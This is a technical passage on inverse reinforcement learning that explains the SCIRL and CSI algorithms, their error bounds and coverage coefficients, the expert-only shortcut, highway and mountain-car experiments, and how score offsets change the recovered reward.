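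The coefficient can be finite but still large. In a variant of the two-state example, staying in R fails one time in a hundred and leaves the expert in L, and the expert then moves straight back to R. L therefore has probability 1/101 under $\rho_E$. Another policy can be in L at every step after the start, so $c(t)=101$ for every $t\ge1$, and with a discount of 0.5 the coefficient is 51. The theorem then improves on the automatic limit only if the classification error is below about 0.98 per cent. A classifier that is right in R and wrong in L has an error of 0.99 per cent, so the bound is useful here only for a classifier with no errors.

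Piot and colleagues give a smaller coefficient without the maximum over all policies, because the proof follows only one policy from the expert's states, the optimal policy for the recovered reward. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, proved for a family of methods in ordinary reinforcement learning that this kind of change can turn an infinite coefficient into a finite one. In the two-state example, the optimal policy for $\theta=(-1,1)$ is the expert's, which never leaves R, so the coefficient falls from infinity to 1. In the example with J, the coefficient stays infinite, as it should, because the optimal policy goes to L.

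The smaller coefficient has limited practical use because calculating it requires the optimal policy for the recovered reward, and finding that policy is the control problem SCIRL was designed to avoid. The coefficient is guaranteed to equal 1 when the expert's policy is optimal for the recovered reward, but then the value gap is zero and needs no bound. Piot and colleagues also assume that the expert can eventually get from any state to any other, which rules out an expert who settles in R permanently.

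Changing the data is a more direct remedy. The proof does not use the fact that $\rho_E$ is stationary, so it works for any distribution of starting states, provided that the errors and the coefficient refer to that distribution. If half of the recorded decisions in the two-state example come from L and half from R, no policy can make a state more than twice as likely as it is in the data, and the coefficient is 1.5. Klein and colleagues did something similar in their driving test, where each demonstration began in a random state. In the example with J, one recorded decision from L in which the expert moved to R although J was available would rule out the reward of 9.

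## Structured classification with expert data alone

SCIRL needs feature expectations for actions the expert rejected, but a recording of the expert contains no examples of those actions. Klein and colleagues proposed replacing the missing feature expectations with a guess, and they did so in their tests of SCIRL.

### What a recording leaves out

Expert-only data are transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ in which $a_i$ is always the expert's action. The feature expectation of any action has two parts, the features of the current state and the discounted feature expectation of the next one:

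$$\mu^E(s,a)=\phi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu^E(s',\pi_E(s')).$$

The features $\phi(s)$ are known, and the recording gives estimates of $\mu^E(s',\pi_E(s'))$ for the states that the expert visits. However, the transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for rejected actions are missing. A longer recording does not help, because an expert who behaves consistently never takes those actions.

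In the two-state example, an expert who starts in L produces the state sequence L, R, R, R and so on. Staying in L has the feature expectation (1.5, 0.5) and moving has (1, 1), so the expert's choice to move shows that R has the higher reward. If "stay" in L also led to R, both actions would have the feature expectation (1, 1), and the choice would give no information about the rewards. The expert could still produce the same recording, so the recording alone can't distinguish the two cases.

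Klein and colleagues accept this, and expect data from the expert alone to give a good estimate for the expert's own action but see "little hope" for other actions.

### A wrong action as a lost step

The shortcut assumes that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step:

$$\hat\mu^E(s,a)=\gamma\,\hat\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s))\qquad\text{for every } a\neq\pi_E(s).$$

Klein explains the idea with a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. An expert is driving, and a joker in the passenger seat briefly pulls the wheel or taps a pedal. The expert soon corrects the disturbance and drives on as before, having lost a moment.

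The formula follows from assuming that a wrong action in $s$ sends the agent to a virtual state where all features are zero. After one step there, the agent returns to $s$ and follows the expert. Everything the expert would have collected arrives one step later, which multiplies it by $\gamma$. Klein and colleagues give the virtual state the transitions of the expert's action in $s$, but the formula requires it to lead back to $s$ itself. They call the assumption optimistic and state that their theorem does not cover it.

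The expert's own feature expectation still has to come from somewhere. The simplest estimate uses the rest of the recorded trajectory. If the expert visits $s_1,\dots,s_N$, then

$$\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=i}^{N}\gamma^{\,j-i}\phi(s_j).$$

One backward pass computes all these sums, since each equals $\phi(s_i)$ plus $\gamma$ times the next. The estimate doesn't require a model, a simulator or matrix inversion.

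Klein points out two weaknesses of the single-trajectory estimate. Each sum uses only one trajectory, so in a highly random problem it can be far from the average. The sums also stop where the recording stops, which makes them less accurate for states near the end. This second error can be large. At a discount of 0.9, the weights of an infinite trajectory add up to 10, but the weights for the first state add up to only 2.71 in a trajectory of three states and 8.78 in one of 20. Klein recommends the single-trajectory estimate for nearly deterministic problems and the least-squares method LSTD-μ otherwise.

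Klein also warns that the shortcut is probably a poor approximation when a small deviation takes the agent into a region with little or no way out, because it assumes that the expert can get back on course. Klein leaves it to whoever sets up the problem to watch for such regions. The shortcut gives every wrong action in a state the same feature vector, so the classifier cannot distinguish braking slightly too early from driving off a bridge.

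### The shortcut in the two-state example

The two-state example has deterministic dynamics and no unrecoverable mistakes. The table uses the exact feature expectations for the expert's actions, so any error comes from the shortcut alone.

| State | Expert's action | Rejected action, exact | Rejected action, shortcut | Expert's minus shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
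| R | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Correct predictions now require $\theta_L+\theta_R>0$ in L and $\theta_R>0$ in R. They no longer require $\theta_R>\theta_L$, as they did in both states with exact feature expectations.

A margin of 1 requires $\theta_L+\theta_R\ge2$ and $\theta_R\ge1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $\theta=(1,1)$. These weights give a reward of 1 in both states, so every policy is optimal, even though the classifier predicts both of the expert's actions correctly with the full margin.

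In L, the assumption that wrong actions only cause a delay is true, since an agent who stays there for one step and then lets the expert take over has lost exactly one step. The shortcut still gives the wrong vector, (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1.5, 0.5), because it leaves out the features of the lost step, during which the agent is in L and collects L's reward. The entries of every exact vector add up to 2, but those of the shortcut's vectors for rejected actions add up to 1, so a wrong action appears to lose some reward even when the reward is the same everywhere.

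Adding $\phi(s)$ back to the shortcut corrects the vector in L, and training then gives $\theta=(-1,1)$ again if the penalty on the weights is small. But in R, the corrected vector for the wrong action is (0, 2), the same as for the expert's action, because the expert already waits in R. No weights can separate the two actions, and the corrected vector still leaves out that moving in R leads back to L.

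The constant reward also undermines the reply to the null-reward objection. The reply was that rewards under which actions tie lead to classification errors. Training still excludes $\theta=0$, but not a positive constant reward, because the actions then tie in their true values but not in the classifier's scores.

The fault appears in the theorem's feature-error term $\bar\varepsilon_Q$. Under the constant reward, all four true action values are 2. The shortcut's scores are 2 for the expert's actions and 1 for the others, so the errors in each state are 0 and −1, and $\bar\varepsilon_Q=1$. If half the recorded decisions come from each state, the coverage coefficient is 1.5 and the theorem bounds the value gap by 3, which is looser than the bound of 2 that always holds. The actual gap is zero, as it is for any constant reward. Someone with only expert data would see a training error of zero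 and could not calculate $\bar\varepsilon_Q$, because it depends on the true feature expectations of the rejected actions.

### A loss in which actions play no part

The example is a case of something more general. Under the shortcut, the difference between the score of the expert's action and that of any other action is

$$\theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s))-\gamma\,\theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s))=(1-\gamma)\,\hat V^E_\theta(s),$$

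where $\hat V^E_\theta(s)$ is the estimated value of following the expert from $s$. The large-margin loss therefore becomes

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big(0,\;1-(1-\gamma)\,\hat V^E_\theta(s_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Training only pushes the estimated value of every recorded state to at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. When the sums are complete, a constant reward of 1 gives every state exactly this value, whatever the expert did.

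If the features depend only on states, replacing the action labels with random ones would change neither the recovered reward nor the training error. This is because the single-trajectory estimate sums the features of the visited states, and the loss is the same for every action other than the recorded one. A low training error is therefore no evidence that the reward explains the expert's choices.

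Testing on new states does not help either, because the shortcut can score the actions in a new state only if the expert's action is already known, and the classifier is supposed to predict that action.

### The highway experiment of 2012

The shortcut nevertheless did well in experiments. Klein and colleagues tested it on a simulated car on a busy three-lane highway, a task that earlier inverse reinforcement learning work had used in several versions. The car can move left or right, accelerate, slow down or carry on unchanged, and can also drive on either verge. It has three speeds, all faster than the traffic. It sees one other car at a time, and when it overtakes that car, another appears in a random lane. Klein notes that at top speed a collision is unavoidable if the new car appears in the same lane.

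The expert was an optimal policy for a reward that Klein and colleagues wrote by hand. Klein's thesis gives the values as 1 for driving at top speed, −0.5 for leaving the road and −1 for a collision. A driver can avoid collisions and stay on the road by driving slowly, or drive fast and sometimes leave the road to avoid collisions.

The 729 states combine nine horizontal positions of the agent's car, three horizontal and nine vertical positions of the other car, and three speeds. The reward had one feature for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Klein and colleagues chose these features because they contain little information about the task. In an earlier version of the simulator, the features were so informative that random positive weights produced acceptable driving.

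Klein and colleagues gave SCIRL $n$ trajectories of $n$ steps, each from a random starting state, with $n$ between 3 and 20, so the data ranged from 9 to 400 transitions. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and repeated each experiment 50 times. They scored each resulting policy by its value under the expert's true reward, averaged equally over all states, including those the expert rarely visited.

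They compared SCIRL with two methods:

- A plain large-margin classifier received the same data and the same features, copied once for each action.
- The projection method, a version of Abbeel and Ng's loop, ran for 70 iterations. Each iteration solved a control problem, and the method calculated everything exactly from the full model.

With about a hundred transitions, SCIRL matched the projection method, and both came close to the expert. The plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL with about ten. The classifier had a separate weight for every combination of state and action, so it could not generalize from a decision recorded in one state to any other state.

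Klein and colleagues did not report exact running times, but they estimated that one run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was about a hundred times faster than 70 iterations of the projection method. That estimate probably excludes the time needed to find a policy for SCIRL's reward. If the projection method spends most of its time solving control problems, solving one of its 70 problems takes about 1.4 per cent of the total, which is more than the roughly 1 per cent implied for the SCIRL run.

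### Mountain car and a rival with extra data

Klein later compared SCIRL on two tasks with a stronger rival, the method from *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) by Boularias, Kober and Peters. It is designed for demonstrations that cover only a small part of a large state space. The method takes a fixed set of trajectories from a non-expert policy, gives more weight to those that score well under the current reward, and adjusts the reward until their weighted feature totals are close to the expert's. This avoids solving a control problem for every candidate reward, but it requires the extra trajectories, which Klein generated by choosing actions at random.

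The first task was mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb straight out. The car must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. A state consists of the car's position and speed. Klein started the expert's demonstrations on the far left, with the car stationary or moving left, but started the tests from anywhere. The expert therefore never showed what to do when the car is near the goal but moving away from it.

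Klein used sets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 expert transitions. The two smallest sets typically contained less than one complete trajectory. The relative-entropy method also used 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each. The features were a grid of Gaussian bumps over positions and speeds, plus a constant. The plain classifier was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can generalise between nearby states.

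Over 100 repetitions, Klein measured how many steps each learned policy took to reach the goal, up to a limit of 300. With 30 expert transitions, SCIRL did better than either other method did with any amount of expert data. Once the data contained at least one complete trajectory, SCIRL was almost as good as the expert. The relative-entropy method beat the classifier, but its results were closer to the classifier's than to SCIRL's.

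The second task was the highway again, with 9, 49, 100, 225 and 400 expert transitions and 100 repetitions. The relative-entropy method also received 100 random walks of ten steps, about 110 times as much data as the smallest expert set and two and a half times as much as the largest. SCIRL finished slightly ahead of this method, and the plain classifier improved only slowly as the expert data grew. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) tested CSI on the same two tasks in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. CSI also needs a guess about rejected actions when only expert data are available.

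SCIRL learned its reward from expert data alone, but to turn that reward into a policy, Klein used the 5,000 random transitions on mountain car and the known dynamics on the highway. Klein is explicit about this and treats the final optimisation as a separate problem. The extra information still matters when comparing SCIRL with the plain classifiers, whose policies used no information about where untried actions lead. SCIRL's policies received that information after the reward was fixed.

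### Why the shortcut worked on these tasks

Both sets of features can express a constant reward, so the failure in the two-state example was possible on both tasks. The form of the loss suggests why it did not happen. Setting the subgradient of $J$ to zero gives

$$\theta=\frac{1-\gamma}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^N\alpha_i\,\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1,$$

with $\alpha_i=0$ for any recorded state that exceeds its margin. The recovered weights are a weighted sum of the expert's own feature totals. With one feature per state, as in the 2012 experiment, this means that states outside the recording get a reward of exactly zero and recorded states get zero or more. The first state of a trajectory contributes only to its own total, while the last contributes to all of them, so the reward tends to be higher where the expert ends up than where it started. A planner that knows the dynamics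 can then find a way from almost anywhere to the places the expert headed for.

The truncated sums also happen to help. Suppose the recording in the two-state example is L, R, R. The three estimated totals are (1, 0.75), (0, 1.5) and (0, 1). The last state has no recorded future, so its own reward must supply the whole margin, which requires $\theta_R\ge2$. The smallest weights that meet all three margins are (0.5, 2). These weights make the expert uniquely optimal because the estimation error keeps the reward from being constant. With better estimates of the expert's feature totals, the solution would again be a constant reward. On mountain car, complete trajectories end at the goal, so the same error raises the reward there. This may partly explain why SCIRL did so well once the data included a complete trajectory.

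A reward built this way reflects where the expert went, even when it had no choice. If both actions in L led to R and both actions in R kept the expert there, the recording L, R, R would still give (0.5, 2). On the highway, a collision the expert could not avoid gets at least as much reward as a state the expert never reached. Such errors do little harm when an expert spends most of its time in good states and can recover from small mistakes, as on these two tasks.

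The experiments do not show how much the large-margin training contributed. In the highway experiment, Klein and colleagues also optimised a random reward, which performed badly, so knowing the dynamics was not enough by itself. A more demanding comparison would have been a reward of 1 for every state in the recording and 0 elsewhere, which requires no training.

SCIRL's performance also depends on the form of the expert's true reward. When Piot and colleagues ran the same version of SCIRL on randomly generated decision problems, it beat a plain classifier if the true reward depended only on the state or was zero almost everywhere, but lost if every state-action pair had its own random reward. In that last case, a record of the states the expert visited leaves out much of what the expert was rewarded for.

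## Cascaded classification and regression: a reward from any classifier's scores

SCIRL requires a reward that is linear in known features, because otherwise the classifier and the reward could not share weights. Klein and colleagues avoid this requirement in CSI (cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning) by accounting for the dynamics only after training the classifier.

### The algorithm

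CSI uses two data sets. One contains states and the expert's actions in them. The other contains transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ from an agent that tries a variety of actions, for instance at random. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a score-based classifier on the expert's data. This gives a score function $q$ and the classifier's policy $\pi_C(s)=\arg\max_a q(s,a)$.
2. For each transition in the other data set, compute
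$$\hat r_i=q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma\max_{a'}q(s_i',a').$$
3. Train a regression method, which learns to predict numbers instead of labels, to predict $\hat r_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$. Its predictions are the recovered reward $\hat R_C(s,a)$.

In the two-state example, suppose the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 1 in each state and the other action a score of 0. The best score is then 1 in both states, so step 2 subtracts 0.5 from every score. Moving out of L and staying in R each get a reward of 0.5, while staying in L and moving out of R each get −0.5. The expert is optimal under these rewards because its action earns more than the other one in each state, but the rewards don't indicate that R might be a better state than L.

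Klein counts the free choice of methods in steps 1 and 3 as a strength of CSI. Step 2 produces a number for each transition, so step 3 can use any regression method, and the reward need not be a weighted sum of features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015) applied CSI to problems where a state is a list of logical facts, such as which block lies on which. They chose CSI partly because most other methods assume a linear reward, which does not suit such states. Their classifier sums the outputs of several decision trees to get a score, and a single tree represents the reward.

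The varied transitions are also easier to collect than the ones SCIRL needs for LSTD-μ, which requires the expert's choice of action in every state that a deviation leads to. CSI uses the classifier's best score in the next state instead, so it does not need the expert after the demonstrations. However, any mistake the classifier makes in those states goes directly into the reward.

### What the regression learns

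With known dynamics, anyone could apply the inverse Bellman equation to the scores exactly and skip the regression:

$$R_C(s,a)=q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

The value $\hat r_i$ replaces the sum over next states with the one next state that occurred. If the next state is random, $\hat r_i$ is random too, but its average for a given state and action is exactly $R_C(s,a)$. This holds because $q$ no longer changes once the classifier is trained, so the best score in each state is a fixed number.

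For example, take the original table of action values as scores. Moving out of L has a score of 1, and the best scores are 1 in L and 2 in R. Suppose moving out of L succeeds with probability 0.8. After a success, $\hat r$ is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, and after a failure it is 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. Its expected value is 0.1, which equals $R_C$. A single sample is off by 0.1 or 0.4, but the average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.02.

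Least-squares regression does this averaging automatically, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean. It can also average over similar states and actions when no pair occurs twice. However, a regression method flexible enough to fit every sample exactly also fits the noise. Some methods also do not estimate the mean, including the support vector regression that Klein used on mountain car. This does no harm there because the dynamics are deterministic.

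The regression in CSI predicts the reward itself, and the algorithm never estimates a transition probability. Arora and Doshi mistakenly write in their survey that CSI uses regression to estimate the transition model and learns the reward afterwards. Klein and colleagues describe the regression in their abstract as the step that provides the reward function, and their pseudocode has no other regression. The difference matters in practice because, for each state and action in the highway task, a full transition model would need 729 probabilities, one for each possible next state, while CSI needs one number.

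### Why the classifier is optimal for its own reward

Moving the sum in the definition of $R_C$ to the other side gives

$$q(s,a)=R_C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation for optimal action values under the reward $R_C$. Only one function can satisfy it. If two did, the largest difference between them would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, and therefore zero. The scores are therefore the optimal action values for $R_C$, and the classifier's policy, which picks the highest-scoring action in each state, is optimal for $R_C$. This holds in every state, including states no one has visited.

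The result holds for any scores. Even if the score table were filled with random numbers, the calculation would give a reward for which the resulting choices are optimal. Optimality for $R_C$ is therefore no evidence about the expert. The only link to the expert is that the classifier mostly picks the same actions.

In SCIRL, by contrast, the scores must be the expert's action values for some reward on the features, so a classifier may fail to fit the expert because no such reward exists. In CSI every classifier has a matching reward, so a poor fit can only come from the classifier or the regression.

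### What the theorem guarantees

Like the theorem for SCIRL, the one for CSI concerns how close the expert comes to being optimal for the recovered reward. Klein credits it to Bilal Piot and notes that it came before the analysis of SCIRL, which it inspired. It has the form

$$0\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R_C}(s)-V^E_{\hat R_C}(s)\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_c\,\Delta q+\varepsilon_R\,(1+C_{\hat\pi})\Big).$$

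The classification error $\varepsilon_c$ and the expert's stationary distribution $\rho_E$ are the same as before. The other quantities are new:

- $\Delta q$ is the largest difference between the best and the worst score in any one state.
- $\varepsilon_R$ is the regression error. In each state, it takes the action for which $\hat R_C$ is furthest from $R_C$, and it averages these errors over the states the expert visits.
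- $C_{\hat\pi}$ is a coverage coefficient for the single policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat R_C$. It has the same form as $C_f$, but without the maximum over all policies:

$$C_{\hat\pi}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\max_s\frac{(\rho_E^\top P_{\hat\pi}^t)(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The proof starts with the exact reward $R_C$. The classifier is optimal for it, and its value in state $s$ is its best score there. If the expert chooses one action and the classifier then takes over, the value is the score of the expert's action. One decision by the expert therefore costs

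$$g(s)=q(s,\pi_C(s))-q(s,\pi_E(s)),$$

and an expert who never hands over pays this cost at every step:

$$V^{C}_{R_C}(s)-V^E_{R_C}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t g(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi_E\Big].$$

The expert loses nothing where the classifier agrees with it and at most $\Delta q$ where the classifier does not. The expert's starting state is drawn from $\rho_E$, so its state at every later step also has distribution $\rho_E$. The average loss per step is therefore at most $\varepsilon_c\,\Delta q$, and the discounted total is at most $\varepsilon_c\,\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$. In the appendix, Klein derives the same bound in two parts, with an auxiliary reward that uses the score of the expert's action in the next state instead of the best score.

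The remaining error comes from replacing $R_C$ with the regression's approximation $\hat R_C$, which changes the value of every policy. The expert's value changes by at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because $\varepsilon_R$ is an average over the states the expert visits. The policy $\hat\pi$ may visit other states, so its value can change by up to $C_{\hat\pi}$ times that bound. Adding these two bounds to the term for the expert's disagreements with the classifier gives the theorem.

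### How the assumptions differ from SCIRL's

The coverage coefficient multiplies the classification error in SCIRL's theorem, but here it multiplies only the regression error. With exact rewards, $R_C$ cancels out any high score in a state that the expert avoids. In the earlier example with a state J that has no exit, SCIRL could give J a reward of 9 without any classification error in R, which made the expert far from optimal. Under $R_C$, a high score in L lowers the reward for moving from R to L by exactly the discounted amount, so leaving R is never better than staying unless the classifier itself would leave. This cancellation requires an accurate reward for moving out of R, though, and the expert never makes that move, so the regression error still needs the coverage coefficient.

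The bound on the classification term is also more useful than SCIRL's. Each of the expert's decisions can lose at most $\Delta q$, so with exact rewards the value gap cannot exceed $\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem multiplies this automatic limit by $\varepsilon_c$, so it improves on the limit for any error rate below 100 per cent. At a discount of 0.99 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the bound is $5\,\Delta q$ instead of $100\,\Delta q$, whereas SCIRL's theorem improves on its automatic limit only for error rates below 1 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates CSI's advantage. Klein points out that $\Delta q$ can include another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because scores that represent long-run values can differ by far more than single rewards do.

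The regression term can easily dominate the bound. With $\Delta q=1$, a discount of 0.99, a regression error of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 10, it contributes 11, about twice as much as a classification error of 5 per cent.

Klein expects $\varepsilon_R$ to be easier to control than SCIRL's error in the feature expectations, since it is an ordinary supervised learning error and many regression methods are available. It is also easier to check. With deterministic dynamics, $\hat r_i$ equals $R_C$, so one can measure the error directly on held-out transitions. With random dynamics, the measurement also includes noise from the next state. In both cases, the held-out set must contain actions the expert rejects in states the expert visits, because $\varepsilon_R$ uses the action with the largest error in each state.

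Klein also warns that the classification errors in SCIRL and CSI are different quantities. SCIRL's classifier receives information about the dynamics through the feature expectations, while CSI's uses only the current state. The same expert may therefore be harder to classify in CSI, so CSI's tighter bound may apply to a larger classification error.

CSI makes a stronger assumption than SCIRL about the distribution of starting states. SCIRL's proof works for any such distribution, so users can fix poor coverage by recording demonstrations from more starting states. CSI's proof twice uses the fact that the expert's states remain distributed according to $\rho_E$. For any other starting distribution, the bound needs an additional coverage coefficient for the expert's policy.

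Klein adds the corollary that if both errors are zero and $\rho_E$ gives every state positive probability, the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the recovered reward. As with SCIRL, this requires that no other action ties with the expert's for the highest score. The two-state example does not satisfy the condition on $\rho_E$, since in the long run the expert spends no time in L.

### Guessing the reward of rejected actions

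If the only data come from the expert, step 2 gives values of $\hat r$ only for the expert's actions. A regression method trained on these values has to extrapolate to the other actions, and Klein observes that it could give them a higher reward than the expert's.

Klein's remedy is to invent the missing values. For each recorded state and each action the expert did not take there, the training set gets an extra example with the value

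$$\hat r_{\min}=\min_i \hat r_i-1,$$

where the minimum runs over all the expert's transitions. With five actions, as on the highway, there are four invented values for every calculated one.

This assumption is stronger than the one behind the classifier, which is that the expert's action is the best in its state once all its consequences are taken into account. The invented values give every rejected action a lower immediate reward than every action the expert took in any state. They also depend on the single lowest value of $\hat r$ in the data, so one unusual transition changes all of them.

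With scores of 1 and 0 in the two-state example, the guess happens to be exactly right. Both of the expert's actions have $\hat r=0.5$, so the rejected actions get −0.5, the same as under $R_C$. But if the best score differs a lot between states, the guess can make the expert's behaviour clearly suboptimal.

Suppose instead that the expert stays in both L and R, and that the scores for staying and moving are 1 and 0 in L, and 21 and 20 in R, so the classifier is right in both states. The calculated rewards are 0.5 for staying in L and 10.5 for staying in R, so both moves get −0.5. Staying in L forever is worth 1, but moving to R and staying there is worth −0.5 + ½ × 21 = 10. The inverse Bellman equation would have given the move out of L a reward of −10.5, which makes the move worth 0 and leaves the expert optimal.

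If the recording covers every state and the regression is exact, the expert is guaranteed to be optimal as long as the calculated rewards differ by less than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. Deviating from the expert's action then loses at least 1 in immediate reward and gains less than 1 later. The limit is 1 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9.

Klein states that the theorem does not cover this variant. The variant does avoid a failure that SCIRL's shortcut can produce, where a constant reward fits the data perfectly and the action labels have no influence. In CSI the labels determine which actions get the low value, and the targets within each recorded state always differ by at least 1, so a regression that fits them well cannot produce a constant reward. This protection comes from the assumption, however, not from the expert's data.

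### CSI against SCIRL on two tasks

Klein tested the expert-only variant on mountain car and the highway, with the same protocol and amounts of expert data as for SCIRL. On mountain car, CSI used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel as its classifier and support vector regression with default settings for the reward. On the highway, it used the structured large-margin classifier and least squares, both with a separate weight for each combination of state and action.

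On mountain car, CSI and SCIRL both did better than the relative-entropy method, even though that method also had random transitions to learn from. On the highway, the three were so close that Klein had to enlarge the plot to tell them apart, and CSI appeared slightly ahead.

To compare CSI with SCIRL, Klein tested whether their average results differed, using Student's t-test where the variances appeared equal and Welch's t-test otherwise. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good on average. Klein counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.01.

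| Mountain car: expert transitions | p-value | Highway: expert transitions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 49 | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 100 | 0.0018 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 225 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | | 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

On mountain car, CSI was better with 10 transitions, and there was no clear difference with more. On the highway, CSI was better with 49 transitions or more. Running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this would lower the significance threshold to about 0.001. Only the differences with 10 transitions on mountain car and with 225 and 400 on the highway would remain significant.

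Even a small advantage can produce very small p-values over 100 repetitions if results vary little between runs, and Klein describes CSI as only slightly better overall. The mountain-car test also doesn't compare the algorithms alone, because CSI used kernel methods and SCIRL used a fixed grid of features.

A calculation suggests that the reward CSI found on the highway favours copying the expert in recorded states. Since this classifier cannot generalise between states, all scores outside the recording are zero. In a recorded state, the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 with five actions are 0.8 for the expert's action and −0.2 for each of the others. At a discount of 0.9, a transition between two recorded states has $\hat r=0.8-0.9\times0.8=0.08$. The invented value for rejected actions is then −0.92. States without data get a reward of zero if the least-squares method picks the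 smallest weights that fit. A planner with these rewards does well to reach a recorded state and copy the expert from there. That is reasonable behaviour on a highway, but the reward does not encode speed, collisions or the edge of the road.

### Offsets that classification leaves open

Scores of 1 and 0 are only one way to classify the expert's actions correctly in the two-state example. Adding 2 to both scores in R gives 2 for moving and 3 for staying, and no choice changes. The best scores are now 1 in L and 3 in R, and the rewards become

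- 0 − ½ × 1 = −0.5 for staying in L
- 1 − ½ × 3 = −0.5 for moving out of L
- 3 − ½ × 3 = 1.5 for staying in R
- 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5 for moving out of R.

The reward no longer depends on the action. It is −0.5 in L and 1.5 in R, so an agent is now rewarded for being in R, whereas before the change it was rewarded for imitating the expert. The data, the classifier's choices and its accuracy are the same in both cases.

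The offsets depend on how the classifier was trained. The large-margin loss compares scores only within a state, so the offsets do not affect it. If every state and action has its own weight, the penalty on large weights makes the scores in each state add up to zero. Once the margin is met, both states have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the reward again favours copying the expert. If the classifier is instead trained by squared error to output 1 for the right action and 0 for the others, the loss fixes the offsets. When states share weights, changing the score in one state also changes scores elsewhere, and the offsets depend on the features.

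SCIRL is an example of shared weights. Its scores in the two-state example were −1 and 0 in L and 2 and 1 in R, which are the scores of 0 and 1 with offsets of −1 in L and 1 in R. The feature expectations force the offsets to differ by 2, which is the difference that makes the reward depend on the state alone.

The choice of offsets can cause a practical problem in the regression. Suppose the regression method can only represent rewards on states, and the data contain each action equally often. With scores of 1 and 0, the regression averages 0.5 and −0.5 in each state and returns a reward of zero everywhere. Adding 2 to the scores in R lets it fit the reward perfectly.

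Munzer and colleagues therefore added a step between classification and regression that searches for offsets that make the reward easy to represent. They suggest minimising the sum of absolute rewards if the regression method favours rewards that are mostly zero. For decision trees, which can output only a limited number of values, they minimise the entropy of the calculated rewards, a measure that is low when a few values account for most of the data. They search for one offset per state in the data, using a general-purpose optimiser.

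They tested this on a simulated table of blocks. In one task, the expert's reward was 1 when all the blocks were in a single stack and 0 otherwise. In another, it was 1 when all the blocks were on the floor and 0 otherwise. The extra step improved the results for every amount of data they tried. Both true rewards take only two values, so the preference for few values suited these tasks.

The two-state example shows how much such a preference can matter. Each row of this table comes from scores that classify the expert's actions equally well, with the same gap of 1 between the two actions' scores.

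| How the offsets arise | Offsets in L and R | L, stay | L, move | R, stay | R, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 1 and 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adding 2 in R | 0, 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SCIRL's scores | −1, 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sum of absolute rewards | −0.33, 0.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squared rewards | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

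Minimising entropy would not distinguish between the first three rows, because each contains two values that occur twice. All five rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, so the difference in value between two policies from any given starting state is the same under each. They are therefore interchangeable for planning in the same environment, at least until a regression method has to approximate them. However, they imply different goals for the agent, and different behaviour if the dynamics change.

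Besides offsets, the training method can decide which of several correct rewards is learned. In Munzer and colleagues' experiments, the rewards learned for unstacking were mostly of two kinds. One was high when the number of blocks with nothing on top equalled the total number of blocks in training. The other was high when no block lay on another. Both are correct for that number of blocks, and the expert would behave the same way under either, but only the second remains correct when the number changes. Munzer and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two rewards depends on hidden hypotheses in the learning method. Mixing demonstrations with four and five blocks resolved the ambiguity, and the resulting rewards worked with six. More varied data can therefore settle some questions that the learning method would otherwise settle by default.

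A more recent method, from *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimates the offset separately. It works with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand, and assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Instead of a classifier, it uses a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into actions like the expert's. This model shows how quickly the expert's action values rise or fall as the action changes slightly. The paper proves that, even with a perfect model, this information determines the action values only up to an offset in each state.

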